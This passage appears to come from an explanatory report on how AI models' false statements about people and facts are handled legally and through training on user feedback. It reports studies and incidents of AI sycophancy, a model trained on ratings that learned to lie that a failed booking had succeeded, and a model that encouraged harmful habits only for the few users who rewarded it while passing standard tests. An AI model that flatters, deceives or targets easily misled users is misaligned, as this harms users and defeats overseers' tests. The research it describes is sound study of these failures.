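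Whether such an answer counts as personal data is also disputed. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the answer appears fictional or factual. The story about Holmen seems to count as personal data by that test, since ChatGPT presented it as fact and mixed it with real details of his life.

A different complaint shows more clearly what OpenAI has been willing to do. Someone in the Netherlands asked the company for the data it held on them and objected to its use in training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person, so it can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but can't find everything about an individual. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and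 not to train on content from their account. This would help someone who wants to be left out of the data, but not necessarily someone like Schrems, because a model trained on fewer mentions of his correct date of birth may be more likely to guess.

Regulators have so far forced little change. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR, including its accuracy principle (Chiara, 2025). A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land, it did so almost entirely on a procedural point, so the ruling settles little about what the accuracy principle requires of a model. Canadian privacy commissioners found in 2026 that users had no way to access, correct or delete the personal data behind ChatGPT's answers. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that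 OpenAI agreed to explain more clearly how people can challenge the accuracy of an answer. That makes it easier to complain but doesn't oblige OpenAI to change the model.

### Suing for defamation

A defamation claim is about the harm a false statement did to someone's reputation. The claimant usually asks for money and sometimes for an order to stop the statement from being repeated. A court can grant either without deciding how a model stores facts.

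Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought one of the first AI defamation cases in 2023, when he sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court dismissed the case in May 2025, so OpenAI did not have to correct the claim or pay Walters. One reason for the dismissal, according to Bensinger in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, was that the journalist hadn't trusted the answer and had quickly found that it was false.

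Wolf River Electric, a solar energy contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers after Google's AI answers stated that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. Bensinger reports that the company's managers tried Google's correction tools without success. PPC Land reported that the company sued in March 2025. The case was still open when Bensinger wrote about it that year, and its present status is uncertain.

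Several later claims against Google have got further or are still at an early stage:

- **Starbuck v. Google.** In July 2026, a judge in Delaware allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue his case over false sexual assault accusations from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, according to Claims Journal (2026).
- **Keene v. Google.** A federal judge in Illinois let part of this case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports James Keene's allegation that Google's summaries were still making false claims about him that month, long after he had told the company. He has yet to prove this.
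- **MacIsaac v. Google.** Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian musician, is seeking at least $1.5 million because a summary falsely called him a convicted sex offender. Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary no longer appears, but by then he had already lost a concert.

A German court has ordered Google to stop its AI summaries from falsely linking two Munich publishers to scams. According to PPC Land, a search on 10 February 2026 still returned much the same answer after the publishers had sent a formal legal warning. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly. The court rejected this because the summary was a self-contained statement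 that gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable, Connor reports for Deutsche Welle. The order is a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

The order requires Google to stop making the claims, but not to change a model. Google can comply by showing no AI summary when someone searches for the publishers, which would also remove any accurate summaries about them. Filtering out only particular sentences would keep the accurate summaries, but it could miss the same accusation in different words, and Google would then risk a fine.

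## How do users' ratings and complaints become training?

Blocking an answer or editing a fact corrects errors one at a time. A developer can also train the next version of its model on users' reactions to bad answers, such as a thumbs-down, a typed "That's wrong" or a second attempt at the question.

Clicking thumbs-down on "The allowance is £80 a week" does not immediately change the model's weights. The product stores the rating, which affects the model only if the developer later selects it for training and releases the retrained model. Developers have disclosed parts of this process.

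### From the click to a new model

Rating an answer usually sends more than the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Someone who rates the last answer in a long chat about their debts may therefore make the whole chat available for training. The version dated 13 March 2026 explains the opt-out but doesn't mention this exception.

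Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for business customers. Anthropic doesn't train on their conversations by default, but if someone clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Customers can switch off the rating buttons. OpenAI also excludes business data by default. In its Playground, where developers try out models, organisations can enable a thumbs-down button that lets users share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

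The next step is privacy filtering. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with their other conversations. That wouldn't remove a name or address the user typed into the chat. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but doesn't describe them in that statement.

Neither company explains on these pages how it chooses among the rated conversations, whether a person or a program checks that a complaint was justified, or which conversations become training data and which become test questions. A developer has to keep training data and test questions separate, because a model trained on a question may answer it correctly without having improved on others. OpenAI has tested a model on conversations that users had flagged, so some complaints evidently become test questions.

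Companies that make coding tools disclose more. GitHub's Copilot assistant has a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. To train it, GitHub uses language models to filter out ambiguous or uninformative training examples. The company trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests each one offline, with its own staff and in an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one.

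Users of a general assistant can't tell whether their thumbs-down had any effect. If the next version answers £84, it may do so only because its training text is newer.

### What users do instead of rating

Ratings are rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. Developers can get much more data from implicit feedback, the evidence of satisfaction or failure in what users say or do next. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model find such feedback in real conversations and sort it into five categories. The examples here are invented:

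| What the user does | After "The allowance is £80 a week" | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the question | "What's the allowance from April?" | Whether the answer was wrong or the question was vague |
| Points out an error and gives the answer | "No, it's £84" | Whether the user is right |
| Points out an error without the answer | "That's not right" | What the right answer is, and whether the user is right |
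| Asks for clarification | "Is that this year's rate?" | Whether the user doubts the answer or wants more detail |
| Approves | "Great, thanks" | Whether the user has checked |

Approval is especially misleading for confident errors. A user who doesn't know the new rate has no reason to object to £80, and may well thank the assistant for the false answer. Many replies aren't feedback. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that a follow-up may move the task forward rather than revise the answer. "What's that a year?", for example, doesn't show whether £80 was right.

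Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another model to remove complaints that reflected only personal taste. A human reviewer checked 165 of its decisions, marked 86.1% as correct and 7.3% as incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. But the model only decided whether a complaint was relevant to other users who asked the same question, and didn't look up whether the user or the assistant was right.

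### Reward models

A reward model predicts how much people will like an answer, so a developer can use it to score answers that nobody has rated. The usual training data are pairs. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model's scores, r, to fit

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The developer then has the assistant write many answers and changes its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its original version, because training on the score alone could ruin other qualities, such as grammar.

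Users normally rate one answer without seeing an alternative, so their ratings don't come in pairs. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired preferences, kept one answer from each pair and trained a reward model to predict whether people had accepted or rejected it. This model was 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. Single ratings can therefore replace pairs fairly well if there are enough of them, although the labels in this test came from a research dataset and were probably cleaner than ordinary users' clicks.

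A reward model trained on users' reactions learns to favor whatever prompted those reactions. Meta's model for heart reactions predicted hearts well, but Han and colleagues found that it seemed poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. They expected it to be useful only for tone and style. A reward model trained on complaints about errors might do better, but it would still depend on users noticing the errors.

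### Training on a good or bad label

A developer can also skip the reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train the assistant directly on answers that carry only a "good" or "bad" label. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each labelled answer, the method calculates

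r = log(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

Training then reduces a loss. In the default version this is

- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad answer

Here z is the reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall from its original version, and β controls how quickly an answer's effect levels off.

Suppose the original model gives the £80 answer with a probability of 0.6 and a user rated it bad. For simplicity, let z = 0 and β = 1. At the start r is 0, so the loss is 0.5. If training halves the answer's probability to 0.3, r becomes log 0.5, or about −0.69, and the loss falls to 0.33. If the user had rated the answer good, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.67.

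In models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a popular method that needs pairs of responses. For one Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples, so it can work with very uneven numbers of good and bad ratings. KTO gives little weight to a label that conflicts strongly with what the model has learned. This offers some protection against mistaken ratings, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the model may also fail to learn from difficult examples it needs.

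These experiments didn't use live ratings. The researchers made most of their labels by splitting existing pairs of answers, calling the preferred answer "good" and the other "bad". A "bad" label doesn't contain the correction. Training on it makes the model less likely to answer £80, but the lost probability could shift to £82 as easily as to £84.

### Learning from the user's reply

A user's reply may contain the missing figure. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models on such replies without ratings or a reward model. A model can often improve its answer after reading the user's objection, and their method relies on this.

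The model first answers a question, and the user replies. The same model then receives the question again, this time with the user's reply as a hint. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, it calculates how likely it would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word) of its original answer. The training signal for each token is

A = log P(token | question, reply, earlier tokens) − log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

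Suppose the model wrote "The allowance is £80 a week" and the user replied "It's been £84 since April". The model gave the token "80" a probability of 0.8 without the reply, but gives it 0.1 with the reply. The signal for that token is log 0.1 − log 0.8, or about −2.1, so training makes "80" less likely when the model next sees the question without the reply. If "week" has a probability of 0.9 both times, its signal is 0 and training doesn't push its probability up or down. If a token's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, its signal is about +0.7 and training makes it more likely.

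Lowering the probability of "80" doesn't by itself favour "84". The full method compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it also raises those that the reply made more likely. For simplicity, the experiments estimated the comparison from one token at each position.

The signal is close to zero when the user's reply is irrelevant. In one example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks "What is 27\*4?", and almost nothing in the email gets a positive or negative signal. A mistaken reply is harder to handle. If the model correctly wrote £84 but gave way when the user insisted on £80, training would make the right figure less likely for all users. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts at manipulation.

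They trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The models therefore learned from complaints about other models' answers. The conversations came from a subset that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. For the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-8B, the researchers repeated the experiment with 14,000 conversations picked at random:

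| Test (score out of 100) | Before | After filtered chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, and even smaller with random conversations. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on mathematics and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

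The researchers mainly compared each trained model with the same model before training. They also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, which cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. This second baseline was easy to beat because the answers came from older models and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The researchers didn't compare their method with KTO, DPO or a reward model trained on the same conversations, so the paper shows that users' replies contain something worth learning, but not that this method is the best way to learn it.

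The experiments measured factual accuracy only indirectly. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after it. Its score on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8 points, which could come from better reasoning as well as better knowledge. Neither test measures whether the models stopped making the errors that users had complained about.

A second set of experiments adapted models to individual users' tastes, such as short and casual answers. After 200 interactions, an AI judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 95% of the time. The adapted model did about as well as the original did when given a written description of the user's tastes in its context. But language models simulated the users, and the judge was told to ignore factual correctness.

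### Trials on live users

Han and colleagues tested their reward model on people using Meta AI. They chose hearts as the feedback signal partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model on rewards for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

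| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts, or 280 more per million replies. The middle version gained 97 per million, but that estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where factual accuracy often matters less.

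The paper's introduction says the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but its figures show that helpfulness fell by about 4% in one version and 16% in the other, and that safety violations rose slightly in both. The reward model had also learned that people often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the assistant began to say goodbye more often, an early sign of the harm such training can do.

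The code editor Cursor retrains its models much more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and receives more than 400 million requests a day. Each round of release and data collection took one and a half to two hours. In a simplified version of its reward, the model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. The model therefore does best to suggest an edit only when p is above 25%.

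The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with about a fifth fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in March 2026 that a new version could be ready every five hours. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests for serious regressions before release. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error.

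Developers of coding assistants can also collect the right answer without asking users for it. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model for Tencent Cloud on the code programmers ended up writing. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever now fills the gap as the correct completion. Another model trims it to the length of a useful suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

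The coding results may not carry over to questions of fact. A programmer can often run a suggestion, see it fail and fix it in the same editor. Someone who reads that the allowance is £80 may not learn that the figure is wrong until the payment arrives, long after closing the chat. The main results of all four trials also measure whether users liked, accepted or kept the output, rather than the share of false statements before and after training.

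### Finding the false claim

A thumbs-down applies to a whole answer, so it doesn't identify which claim is false. Suppose an assistant writes that an allowance is £80 a week, that it is tax-free, that claims must arrive within three months and that savings don't affect it. If the user clicks thumbs-down because something is false, any of 15 combinations of those four claims could be wrong. The user may also have disliked the tone or been disappointed by a correct answer. Han and colleagues note that in a long conversation, the rating may reflect earlier replies or the user's own prompts.

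Training on the label alone makes the whole answer less likely, including any true claims in it. With enough ratings, the effect on true claims may average out, because £80 would appear in many disliked answers while the true claims around it varied. A rare error may never get enough ratings for this to happen. Training on the user's reply helps locate the error if the reply mentions the rate, but a bare "That's wrong" doesn't show which tokens were wrong.

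Checking an answer against sources can supply information that a rating lacks. A person or a program splits the answer into separate claims, looks each one up and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. If the official page gives £84 and the answer gives another figure, the developer knows which claim was false and what should replace it. The developer can then make a training pair from two copies of the answer that differ only in that figure, so that training can't reward a difference in tone or length instead. Thumbs-down ratings still help developers choose which of millions of answers to check first.

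The check can go wrong too. A claim that doesn't appear in the source may still be true, and the source may be out of date. Even strong models often misjudge whether evidence supports a claim, as the climate tests showed, and AI judges sometimes overlook a repaired answer. A developer would therefore need people to check at least a sample. A figure learned in training goes out of date, as a saved note does, so for a rate that changes every April it would be better to reward the model for looking up the current page.

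## When does training on users' reactions make an assistant worse?

A rating records whether the user was satisfied, and people who believe a false answer are usually satisfied with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people ask about the weekly allowance and the assistant tells them all that it is £80. Fifty of them know that it rose to £84, and half of those click thumbs-down. The other 950 have no reason to doubt the answer, and a tenth of them click thumbs-up. The false answer gets 95 good ratings and 25 bad ones, so training on the unadjusted ratings would probably make the assistant more likely to repeat it. "I'm not sure of the current rate, so check gov.uk" would be a better answer, but users would find it less satisfying.

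Meta's trial with heart reactions showed signs of both problems. Han and colleagues found that users tended to give hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, which may not always be correct. Their reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped. Those refusals mostly concerned unsafe requests, but an honest "I don't know" could easily get a low score for the same reason.

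### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting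 sycophancy.

Adding a signal based on users' reactions can make an assistant worse even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering answer scores higher overall once predicted feedback makes up more than about 43% of the total weight.

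Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it counted thumbs ratings, which were also used in training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test based on those ratings.

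OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April, it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. Until then it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, add a trial phase for volunteers, and include known limitations when it announces an update.

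It is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only that signal. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later supported this. In tests of 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

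OpenAI didn't report whether the updated model also made more factual errors. Training for a friendlier manner can have that effect. In the Oxford experiment reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief.

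### How training amplifies agreement

A small preference for agreement in the ratings can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer g points higher than every correction. In this simplified case, their formula gives a new probability after training of

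p′ = p·e^(βg) / (p·e^(βg) + 1 − p)

β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. If the model starts with a 20% chance of agreeing (p = 0.2) and agreement scores one point higher than correction (g = 1), the chance of agreeing rises to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. If correction scores one point higher instead, the chance falls to 8% at β = 1. A model that starts out nearly certain of the truth changes less. With p = 0.01 and g = 1, its chance of agreeing reaches only 7% at β = 2.

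Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, so optimizing a reward can either increase or reduce sycophancy.

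Human raters don't favour agreement everywhere either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of people's choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. The collections differed sharply on false moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Paid crowdworkers in another collection favoured it by 3.4 points, and people in the third, which was designed to capture diverse values, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

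This is worrying for thumbs ratings, which also come from the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that such ratings would produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people, partly because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it. The comparison doesn't confirm this, because the three collections also differ in their questions and instructions.

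### Pleasing the users who are easiest to mislead

An earlier experiment produced much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used a version of KTO, which needs only "good" and "bad" labels. In one setting, a customer asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the customer couldn't see. Customers disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all.

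In another setting, users sought approval for harmful habits such as drug use. The researchers made only 2% of them likely to reward encouragement, and the text describing each user contained clues to their character. The model learned to encourage the 2% and still gave the others sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because the harmful answers appeared only with the 2%.

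Replacing up to 75% of the training data with safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, and it stopped the model from lying about bookings. But the model then talked customers out of booking more often, which the filter was less likely to catch.

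Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and used language models to play all the users. The problems found since then in real products, such as GPT-4o's flattery and the extra goodbyes from Meta's assistant, are milder. The evidence that people reward such behaviour has also improved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, and that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the model. None of this shows that a deployed assistant has learned to single out vulnerable users, though a test that averages over all users could easily miss it.

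### A year of nightly lessons

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from its users every night for weeks or months. Small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, carried out 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night a judge selected the attempts that seemed to have gone well, and the model trained on them through a small set of added weights. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some lasting a simulated year.

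Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to buy a product that matched a request. It scored about 13 out of 100 before training. The first experiment compared ways of choosing the lessons, with four or five runs for each:

| What decided whether an attempt became a lesson | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
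| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then declined. In five runs that each lasted a year, where the model also saw the user's words, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. The only year-long run that used true outcomes ended at 61.

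Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge and kept it fixed during the run. The judge received the request and the user's reaction, but not what the assistant had done. The first version worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly to the result. The second version had more realistic users, who were sometimes vague or polite about failures, and three of its five runs collapsed to scores of 0–3 after one night.

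In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying. The judge gave this reaction the top score, so the attempt became a lesson. Each collapsed run had trained on one to three such reactions on the first night. The main skill the model could learn in this shop was completing a purchase, and these lessons trained it not to. Before training, it bought something in 19% of test tasks. That rose to 99% after two weeks of correct lessons but fell to 4% in the collapsed runs.

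The third version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of recorded give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the scores of the runs trained on true outcomes, while the fifth collapsed after one misclassified give-up. By day 60 the four had fallen to 9–22, although at least 90% of their lessons were still sound. They had received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

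Clear verdicts from users didn't help when the users couldn't see the result. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. The judge read the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. Choosing conversations at random might have done about as well, since the larger model initially completed 25% of the airline test tasks and 11% of the retail ones. Before training, airline customers' reactions counted as approval more often after failures (30%) than after successes (6%). This may be partly because the right answer in some airline tasks is to refuse the request.

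Over 30 days, training on customers' reactions lowered the larger model's overall success rate from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so the reactions can't explain the whole fall. About three-quarters of the true-outcome training examples came from airline tasks, so the model may have lost skills it practised less. On airline tasks, where the difference was clearest, the larger model finished at 35% with true outcomes and 2% with customers' reactions.

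Across 97 two-week runs in WebShop, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.81, or −0.61 without the runs trained on true outcomes. Part of this correlation is circular, because once a model has collapsed, nearly all its new lessons come from failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Among the 20 runs that used a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0–3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

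A single researcher did this work with very small models and simulated users, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop users. The third judge's instructions also included an example almost identical to the polite give-up that the second judge got wrong, so its success in the shop wasn't an independent test. The sudden collapses may not happen in large assistants. These runs had at most six lessons on the first night, so one mistake could make up most of the training. One misread thank-you would hardly affect an assistant trained on thousands of ratings at once, though the assistant would still learn a mistake that most users share.

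### Which remedies could help?

An assistant that learns only from clear verdicts no longer learns from mere politeness, but it still learns from a "Perfect, thanks" sent by someone who doesn't know the new rate. This restriction also discards useful feedback. Kongsilp's third judge classified only 59% of plain acceptances as approval, down from 70% for the second.

Giving more weight to users who could check the result deals with the cause more directly. A programmer who has run the code knows more about whether the assistant was right than a customer whose booking is in a database they can't see. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user can check the result, and suggests also learning from later actions, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking. This weighting is still only a proposal. The shop and the customer-service test differed in much more than what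 users could see, so comparing them doesn't measure the benefit of the weighting. Developers also often can't tell who has checked, because someone reading last year's letter would say that they had.

In the £80 example, the developer could find the error by checking complaints against the official page, and could then disregard the 95 good ratings. But if none of the 1,000 users had known the new rate, nobody would have complained. Developers therefore also need to check a random sample of the answers that users liked.

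Another option is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the simplified example, a one-point penalty keeps the chance of agreeing at 20%. The method needs a reliable way to recognise both false beliefs and subtle agreement with them, and the researchers haven't tested whether the minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of training. Even if it does, it wouldn't correct sycophancy the model had before this training.

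Testing for sycophancy before release might have caught the GPT-4o update, whose flattery was obvious to users within days. Detecting a behaviour that affects 2% of users requires a test that covers different kinds of people and includes conversations like those used in training, as Williams and colleagues recommend. The test must also include users who are right, because an assistant that never changed its answers when challenged would pass a test made up only of mistaken users.

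## Can training make an assistant less sure when it is likely to be wrong?

Instead of training on users' reactions, a developer can reward the model for answering correctly when the right answer is known. But this also encourages confident errors if "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, because the model then loses nothing by guessing. OpenAI argued in *Why language models hallucinate* that this is a main reason such errors persist. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises the argument and adds an experiment.

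### Errors that start in pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's researchers proved that this tends to produce a model that makes some false statements, even if the text contains none.

Their proof rests on a comparison between writing true statements and recognizing them. A model gives every possible statement a probability, so a researcher can use it as a true-or-false test by counting statements above a certain probability as true. Suppose the researcher runs this test on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The proof shows that, roughly,

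share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements the test gets wrong

This holds if false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining encourages. A model seldom makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, which let it learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday isn't in the training text, every date is about equally plausible to the model, and 364 of the 365 are wrong.

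A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once matter because statisticians use their share to estimate how much the text has left out. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since the text repeats it many times. The rate of a small local benefit probably appears only a few times, as a birthday does, so models are more likely to get it wrong.

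These errors aren't inevitable in a finished assistant. OpenAI points out that a program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training could therefore remove many of the errors if the scoring rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" when it is unsure.

### Why guessing wins

If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess never scores worse than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right. A model that guesses a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. OpenAI looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit but could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

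Developers use such benchmarks to choose between models and training methods, so the scoring affects what they release. Kalai and colleagues illustrated this by having Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This simple safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of right answers, because some discarded answers had been correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it.

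Training often uses the same scoring. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), nearly all successful methods for training models to reason step by step give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else.

### Making a wrong answer cost something

OpenAI's remedy is to subtract points for errors. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

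p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

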